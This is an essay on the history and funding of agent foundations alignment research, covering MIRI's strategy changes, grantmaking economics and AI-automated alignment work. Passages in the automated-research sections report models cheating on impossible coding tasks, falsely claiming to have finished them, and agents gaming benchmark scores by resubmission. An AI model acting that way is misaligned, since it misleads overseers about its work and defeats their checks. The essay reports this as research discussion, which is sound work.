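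One participant in the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argued that no behavioural test can rule out such a plan. Another agreed that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but thought that agent foundations researchers too often conclude that they can learn almost nothing about superintelligence from current systems. Both can be right, because experiments on current models can show which kinds of misbehaviour training produces without showing that a future model is free of them.

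Soares gives another reason for caution in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He thinks interpretability researchers are laying an important foundation for a science of artificial minds, but that most AI engineers now build enormous networks without trying to understand minds. If he is right, then even if future AI closely resembles today's, the resemblance will help less than it seems to, because nobody understands today's AI very well.

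### Is there enough time?

Aschenbrenner also wanted plans that might work within five years. He compared interpretability, a slow research programme, to securing a nuclear reactor by doing particle physics two hours before someone switches it on. Interpretability is experimental, so the argument from short timelines applies to slow empirical research as well as slow conceptual work. It applies most strongly to agent foundations because researchers in that field have no date by which they expect a usable result.

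The argument against funding conceptual work now assumes that dangerous AI will arrive soon, that theory will take longer, and that an unfinished theory is worth little. A donor can accept that dangerous AI will probably arrive soon and still fund some theory. If there is a 30% chance that researchers have 20 more years, a project that needs all 20 has 30% of the expected value it would have if that time were guaranteed.

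The third assumption looks weaker if AI systems take over much of the research. Theorists would need to have a good statement of the problem by then, and AI could help solve it. However, finding that statement may be the slowest part, so theorists might still not be ready in time.

### Should unproven theorists face a different bar?

Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) both admitted that they struggled to judge some theoretical work. Relying on an expert's judgement doesn't solve the problem because, as Carlsmith notes, alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Requiring a strong track record, as Open Philanthropy did for agency research in 2025, helps a funder avoid some bad theoretical work, but newcomers rarely have such a record.

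In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant said that grantmakers should simply give money to talented young people with ideas. Another replied that funders had already tried this with many short career grants, and that a higher bar made sense because nothing field-changing had come of them.

A third participant agreed that the bar should be high but wanted it to have a different shape. The main proposals were:

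- commitments of at least two years, with few required outputs
- decisions based on how a person's thinking develops over a year or more of light mentorship
- as much credit for a good criticism as for a new idea
- awards chosen by experienced alignment researchers, who might have five each to give

The short grants were a poor test of this proposal. Open Philanthropy's career grants, for example, mostly lasted less than a year, and by default it did not renew them. Even a fair test could easily miss a rare success. If one in 50 newcomers would make a major contribution, a funder who backed 20 newcomers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no major contributions.

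Experienced researchers might still choose people who share their assumptions, and an outside donor would find that hard to detect. Another participant worried that newcomers would waste much effort on new ideas unless they first understood why earlier agent foundations research had run into difficulty.

### Failures that nobody can safely test for

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case that experiments have limits. They observe that developers can't give an advanced AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the advanced system.

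Other sciences have survived bad judgement because later experiments corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. AI developers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because they could deploy a system they wrongly believe is safe before anyone finds the error.

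More experiments won't necessarily help catch a dangerous model, because safety tests can share a blind spot. If ten independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing the model, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a blind spot that makes them all miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, however many similar tests a company adds.

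Theory may not be able to fill the gap, because a theorem about ideal agents also depends on assumptions that nobody can test on a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible ways forward: better methods of supervising AI, and better predictions of how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Both need theory and experiments, but not the mathematics of ideal agents that MIRI pursued.

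### What would people ask an AI researcher to do?

Many AI companies plan to use AI systems to do alignment research. One critic of Open Philanthropy's grants thought the funder was relying on this plan while neglecting part of the work the plan depends on. The critic argued that people have to understand the alignment problem much better before they can ask an AI to solve it, and that this understanding requires philosophy and mathematics.

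People also have to recognise a good answer. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* summarises a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people don't know how to do the research, they may train an AI to repeat their own bad ideas. They would only have to grade research, which is easier than producing it, but the essay concedes that it might not be much easier.

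Current models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. On a fuzzy question, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, people may approve a wrong answer. Training the AI to win their approval would then remove only the mistakes they notice.

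In reply, Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to test ways of supervising the rest of alignment research. The first goal would be an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human researchers, which should be easier to make safe than a superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this goal won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

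If he is right, much of the theory can wait until AI can help with it. But he still assumes people will need more conceptual research on the way to superintelligence, and he worries most about evaluating that kind of research. His plan depends on experiments showing which methods of supervision fail before anyone relies on them. A donor who doubts that experiments will show this has a good reason to fund theory about supervision now, including debate. The critic's point about understanding the question provides more support for agent foundations, because an AI can't pursue the right goal unless someone can define what a goal is or find a way to do without the definition.

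### Where does an extra dollar do more?

AI companies pay for many safety experiments themselves, and they have the computing power and access to the newest models. If a company would have run an experiment anyway, a donor who pays for it adds little. Defenders of theory therefore argue that donors achieve more by funding work on which companies spend less.

For a donor with $1 million, the expected value of a grant is roughly

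$$\text{value} = p \times r \times v$$

where *p* is the chance that the research turns out to matter, *r* is the share of the work that nobody else would have paid for, and *v* is the value of $1 million of research that does matter.

Suppose *p* is 10% for theory, as Dewey estimated for MIRI's agenda in 2017, and 50% for experiments. Suppose *r* is 90% for theory and 20% for experiments, and *v* is 1 for both. All these inputs are guesses, and Dewey's figure may be too high for one extra grant because it was for a whole, mature agenda.

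| Assumptions | Experiments | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Others would pay for only half of the experiments | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Others would pay for 95% of the experiments | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Theory has a 2% chance of mattering | 0.10 | 0.018 |

In the first row, experiments are five times as likely to matter, but replaceability cancels almost all of that advantage. Small changes to the guesses change which option comes out ahead. Donors can't use the calculation to decide what to fund, but it shows that someone who thinks theory will probably fail can still reasonably prefer to fund it.

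The weakest assumption is that *r* is the same for all experiments. Companies have good reason to pay for work that makes their products more reliable, but less reason to pay for outsiders to check their safety claims. For independent checks, *r* might be 90%, giving a value of 0.45. The argument is therefore strongest against donating to experiments that companies have good reason to fund, and it doesn't favour theory over all experimental work.

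The equal values of *v* are also doubtful. With so much money going into experiments, the best projects may already have funding, so the next million may achieve less. The same could happen quickly in agent foundations, which has so few researchers that a large donor might run out of good people to fund.

### AI-produced mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If AI could produce alignment theory as cheaply, a donor's money would buy far more of it.

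Some of the mathematics in OpenAI's manuscripts was wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others, and OpenAI revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some of the others might contain serious errors.

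Someone also has to work out which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems.

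This difficulty would be greater in alignment. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "accepts correction", but not that the definition describes what operators want. Most open problems in mathematics already have an agreed statement, whereas agent foundations researchers are often still trying to state theirs. Some mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific. If it did, AI may soon help formulate problems too, though choosing a question in an established field is easier than deciding what an agent is.

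Suppose a theorist spends 40% of her time on proofs and the rest on finding the right definitions. If AI made the proofs ten times faster, a 100-day project would take 64 days, and it would still take 60 if the proofs were instant. Her salary would pay for more research than before, which is an argument for funding her. That argument is weaker for a theorist whose main skill is proving things.

A donor could also save the money until AI can do the other 60 days' work. The risk is that few people would then be able to judge the results, because learning a field like agent foundations takes years and someone has to pay people while they learn.

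### Automated alignment researchers

AI has also made some experimental alignment research much cheaper. Chen and colleagues built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again.

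For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, and paying one researcher for eight hours costs $1,200.

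The contest was uneven because each researcher had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

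These results make it harder to justify paying people to find fixes for well-known failures, especially as companies can use their own models to do it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An outside donor could not have paid for that test without Anthropic's cooperation. ARIA had already cancelled its machine learning strand because it expected commercial models to catch up.

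Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that an agent can't make progress on a failure that has no benchmark. Someone still has to work out which new failures a more capable system might have, and what would count as evidence of them. This is conceptual work, though people who know language models well may be better suited to it than people who prove theorems about ideal agents.

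## Did funders withdraw from agent foundations, or did researchers leave it?

Funders withdrew from agent foundations, and researchers also left it. MIRI's leaders lost hope in the field while they still had money to fund it, and in 2024 they parted ways with its best-known research team. The team's theorists planned to continue, but some struggled to find funding.

If funders caused the decline, projects should close when their money runs out, and new ones should start when funding returns. Work that stops while there is still money, and doesn't resume after a large gift, would suggest that researchers caused it. MIRI is a good test case because it has published both its accounts and the reasons for its decisions.

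### How MIRI's research changed

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013. In 2017, one of its best years for donations, MIRI prioritized a new set of research directions. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that his team was writing software to test its ideas and hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent as a basis for AI, one that people could understand from the start.

Soares saw this as a new approach to the same project. He called the goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. At ten, he couldn't make sense of adding 8 to infinity, but at 20 he could, because he had learned concepts that the best mathematicians of 1700 lacked. He thought that people's ideas about aiming an AI system at a goal were still as confused as his ideas about infinity had been at ten.

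MIRI could also employ more people on the new research directions, because good engineers from many backgrounds could help with them. For agent foundations, it had only known how to employ an unusual kind of mathematician. So even in 2018, more money would not have produced much more agent foundations research.

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. He worried that some could help people build more powerful AI, and thought no one could tell in advance which ones. An insight might turn out like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors to make results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas of the second kind, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings.

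Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to raise money, recruit people and get useful criticism. MIRI hadn't adopted it earlier because of these drawbacks, and could now partly because funding seemed less of a constraint. The 2017 donations therefore probably made it easier for MIRI to stop showing donors its work.

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the new research to end soon. By December 2020 he thought it had "largely failed", and neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, but he thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project. In a summary of the same update, MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as good.

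That failure concerned the directions begun in 2017, and MIRI kept working on agent foundations. One of its favourite results of 2020 was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Mathematical models usually give an agent a fixed boundary, across which it sends actions and receives observations. Garrabrant treated the boundary as a choice about how to divide up a situation. For example, one could describe a company's decision as the act of the company, its board or its chief executive. His mathematics relates such descriptions to one another.

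### The decision to let the team go

MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, while its leaders looked unsuccessfully for a better plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

In 2023, OpenAI's newest language models were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI (2023) announced new leaders that autumn and said technical research was no longer its top priority.

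MIRI (2024) put policy and communication ahead of research in its strategy for that year. It had polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Someone who believes this has little reason to start work on a theory that might take 20 years. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to think that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and wanted to find ways to make people smarter first.

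One MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the strategy, arguing that MIRI had a greater advantage over other organisations in research. The dissenter wanted more experimental staff, and wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply. But according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation now had more hope in governments agreeing to halt AI development than in anyone solving alignment in time.

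MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI had considered and rejected both giving the team a different focus and offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would have handled the administration while the team relied on its own restricted funding.

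The table sets these decisions against MIRI's net assets. The last column divides them by what MIRI spent in the following year.

| Date | What MIRI decided | Net assets | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | To stop relying on the 2017 directions | $9.6 million (end of 2020) | 1.4 |
| 2021–2022 | To support agent foundations on a smaller scale | $29.6 million (end of 2021) | 5.6 |
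| Autumn 2023 | To put communication above technical research | $23.8 million (end of 2022) | 3.4 |
| June 2024 | To part with the agent foundations team | $19.7 million (end of 2023) | 3.0 |

MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. If the team had five members who each cost $200,000 a year, keeping them would have used about 5% of MIRI's reserves annually. The refusal of fiscal sponsorship also suggests that money was not the obstacle, since the team's restricted funding would have covered that arrangement.

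Money may still have mattered a little, because funds spent on theorists' salaries couldn't go to the policy work that MIRI now thought more urgent. But new donations should ease that kind of shortage. In 2026 two large gifts and a fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, yet there is no sign that it tried to rebuild the team.

### When an employer stops believing

So far, this supports the view that researchers left the field, but the researchers who lost hope, Soares and Yudkowsky, also controlled the budget. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

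From the team's point of view, MIRI had acted like a funder declining to renew a grant. Its reasons were also similar to those of other funders. Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted in 2016 that agent foundations would help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and in 2024 MIRI's own leaders doubted that it would help in time.

In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one reader questioned the decision, asking why an organisation that wanted to pause AI wouldn't sponsor the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations for MIRI to support it. The staff member personally still thought the field did more good than harm.

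Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team. They came to think that the theorists would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had no hope for their work. Someone else suggested that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might be more willing to support the theorists once they had left. These hopes were reasonable, and what happened next is a fair test of whether funding was available to the theorists.

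### Where the theorists went

In August 2024, Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had lost much of his research time that year, first to MIRI's decision process and then to job and grant applications. He had no funding yet, but he expected to continue with agent foundations because people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

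Demski called his main programme "tiling agents". It starts from the problem of how a system that rewrites itself can trust its next version, which is much the same problem that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper starts from. Demski wanted to find the conditions under which the system would pass on a safety property, such as letting its operators switch it off. He thought the same mathematics might help people decide when to trust an AI.

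Demski set up a Patreon page, where supporters pay monthly, with an initial top tier of $50. He would have needed about 167 supporters at that level to earn a salary of $100,000 a year. Readers told him to ask for more, and when he added a $500 tier, somebody promptly took it. He would still have needed about 16 more supporters at $500 to reach that salary. He didn't expect Patreon to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications.

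He also had doubts about how MIRI had done its research. Working in secret had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback slowed the research a lot. The idea had always been that something would happen if MIRI found something good enough, but he was never clear on what. He planned to publish more, which would also give grantmakers work to evaluate.

The new organisation never fully formed. Its supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. In the same LessWrong discussion, a member of AFFINE reported that the network received "relatively small amounts", that the theorists still had no institutional home, and that they would probably keep applying for money separately.

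Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, a copy of SFF's own list, gives the two sums from the 2025 round as $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. Split among three people, the first would come to $55,000 each, before any overheads. Sam Eisenstat, another theorist who had worked at MIRI, got much more in the same round, $593,000. It is unclear who has paid Garrabrant since he left.

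This part of the history fits the funding explanation, because people with a strong record in the field wanted to continue and some could raise only part of the money they needed. SFF funded them, but its grants offered much less security than a salary at MIRI.

It's harder to find a named theorist who quit for lack of a grant. Such cases could have been common without being recorded, because grantmakers publish their awards but not their rejections, and people rarely announce that a six-month stipend wasn't renewed. The Long-Term Future Fund probably turned away some theorists, among other applicants, when it raised its standard after FTX collapsed, but nobody has published a count.

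### John Wentworth's explanation

John Wentworth thinks researchers leave hard problems even when no funder sets out to cut that work. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagined two newcomers with similar training. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to policy. Bob works on debate between AIs. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps going. Funders can see Bob's results, so they keep paying him, although Wentworth thinks they do nothing to solve the hard part of alignment.

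Different dropout rates can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between hard theory and easier experiments. Each year, 60% of the theorists leave because they run out of ideas or grants, compared with 20% of the experimenters. After three years, about 3 theorists and 26 experimenters remain. Theory's share has fallen from a half to about a ninth, even though no funder has changed its standards and nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

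Wentworth added a psychological explanation, that researchers flinch when they see the real difficulty and no way to begin, and turn back to an easier problem within seconds. They find a reason only later, such as that their work will help with near-term AI, which will then solve the rest.

He proposed recruiting different people. He blamed the field's reliance on student groups, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He thought real progress takes roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and he wanted such people to form their own community, mostly separate from the existing field.

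Wentworth gave no data. He assumed that most current work was misdirected, referred readers elsewhere for the arguments, and admitted that he was being unfair to the people he described. His own career also fits his account poorly, since two funders had paid him for years to work on natural abstraction. But Alice resembles the leaders of MIRI fairly closely. Soares, for example, worked on a hard problem, judged that progress was too slow, and ended up in policy.

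### What his critics said

In the LessWrong comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported argued that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was doomed. The researcher said MIRI's pessimism also discouraged people directly, because if MIRI was right, there was little point in trying. The researcher still thought that any serious approach to alignment needed the broad aims of agent foundations. On this account, when MIRI's leaders left agent foundations, other people lost confidence in it, possibly including some funders.

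A second critic disputed that easy work is useless, citing the history of language models. For years, experts in language had insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns without real understanding, so making them bigger could not be progress. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that showed how reliably larger models improve. The critic argued that experiments that look shallow now could turn out equally well. Wentworth conceded part of this. He thought interpretability might plausibly be on course to handle the central problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

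A later reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a correct decision to work on problems people can solve. That is a fair point about experiments, but it doesn't contradict Wentworth's account of how the field changed, because people could leave hard problems for lack of progress whether or not leaving was wise.

One commenter repeated the objection that theorists lack feedback on whether their work is useful. Another noted that if good work can go years without visible results, funders can't easily decide whom to support. Both researchers and funders therefore have trouble judging the work, so the explanations that funders withdrew and that researchers left partly overlap.

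### Choosing what will get paid

Researchers can guess which topics lead to grants and jobs and choose their work accordingly, without first having a proposal rejected. When they do, it is hard to tell whether funders or researchers withdrew first.

Suppose a graduate would value a year of theory at 10 and a year of experiments at 6. She thinks she has a 25% chance of being paid to do theory and a 70% chance of being paid to do experiments. The expected value is then 2.5 for theory and 4.2 for experiments, so she applies for the experimental job. No funder has turned her down, and a survey would show that she works on experiments by choice. She would choose theory instead if she thought her chance of being paid for it was above 42%.

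Her choice also affects the funder. A grantmaker who sees few good theory proposals has little reason to hire someone who can judge them, and without that person the next proposal is less likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy may have been in roughly this position in 2025, when it advised applicants who could choose their topic to avoid the area that contained agent foundations.

There is some direct evidence that people choose this way. One critic of Open Philanthropy wrote that many promising people who wanted to work on theory were doing things they could tell wouldn't matter, "because that's where the jobs are". The critic had recently met two who had more or less burned out as a result. A physics doctoral student replied to Wentworth that they would be willing to work as an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions. The only way in they knew of was the training programme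 MATS, which they feared would lead them to the easy problems Wentworth had described.

These are only a few anecdotes, and the critic was arguing for more theory funding. But the expectations had a real basis, since by late 2024 Benjamin Todd reported that Open Philanthropy had judged most agent foundations organisations to be below its bar. It must therefore have considered and turned down some theorists before others stopped asking for funding.

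### Jobs at AI companies

AI companies strengthen this pull because they hire far more people for experiments than anyone employs for agent foundations. Evan Hubinger, for example, was at MIRI in 2020, where he compared proposals for safe AI on paper and analysed them with complexity theory. He later joined Anthropic and led experiments on deceptive language models. His subject stayed much the same, but he could now study it in trained systems, so salary may not have been the main attraction.

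Wentworth suspected that companies also shape which ideas succeed. He imagined the head of an AI company who wants to win the race and needs a safety strategy. One adviser says that alignment is too hard to solve during a race. Another adviser's views can, with some effort, be read as allowing a race. The company adopts a version of the second adviser's views, and everyone it hires for safety works within them. Wentworth offered this as a story, not as evidence, but companies have little reason to employ people who think the company should stop.

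Company jobs can disappear too. In 2024, a month before MIRI's theorists left, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. But its members had skills many other employers wanted, while a theorist who leaves agent foundations usually has to retrain.

### Would people come back?

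If expectations of quick results are keeping people away, an organisation that promises not to demand them should attract some of those people. AFFINE tried this in 2026 with a month-long seminar for 30 participants in the Czech Republic. The organisers asked for no papers and told participants to spend the month thinking about the hardest parts of alignment. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy were among the mentors.

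According to the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, participants did not believe the organisers at first. They kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and do that, because in their experience somebody always judges the output. The organisers finally got through by telling them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant headway on in a month. The organisers think funding and status push newcomers towards work that others can easily assess, and this experience fits that view.

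Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. They had chosen to attend, though, and people can recommend a month-long seminar without wanting a research career. Some wanted to work in governance or public communication and had no plans to do research.

The seminar does show that interest in theory had survived MIRI's change of direction. Demski's interest had survived too, and he reported in 2026 that the latest AI models let him keep making progress as he never had before. In a funding request, Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, however, the organisers proposed to pay themselves only the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar and a longer fellowship, in a year when Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion.

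Other programmes had received modest support. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation on the grounds that PIBBSS backed basic research that was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than expected. PIBBSS's organisers were interested in working with AFFINE.

### Which explanation fits which case

It helps to ask two things about each case: whether money was available, and whether the people doing the work wanted to continue.

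| Case | Was there money? | Did they want to continue? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 directions, 2020 | Yes | The leaders did not | Researchers left |
| Alexander Turner's move to experiments | Yes, for both kinds of work | He changed direction | Researcher left |
| MIRI's agent foundations team, 2024 | Yes | The team did, the leaders did not | Employer withdrew |
| Demski and AFFINE after 2024 | Some, but not enough | Yes | Lack of funding |
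| Groups below Open Philanthropy's bar | Yes, but not for them | Apparently | Funder declined |
| Newcomers who chose experiments | They expected little | Some would have preferred theory | Expectations |
| Open Philanthropy and MIRI after 2020 | Yes | Less and less | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because both sides had reasons to stop at about the same time. Open Philanthropy had never been convinced by the mathematics. MIRI had just reported that its main research programme had largely failed, and it could soon fund itself from the cryptocurrency gifts. There is no public record that MIRI applied again.

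The order of events suggests that funders did not cause the initial move away from agent foundations. MIRI stopped treating agent foundations as its top priority in 2017, the year Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI, and parted with the team when it had enough in reserve to cover three years of spending. Funders had more influence over what happened afterwards. A commitment of a few million dollars a year for several years would probably have kept MIRI's former theorists together and given newcomers somewhere to apply, but none of the large funders offered one.
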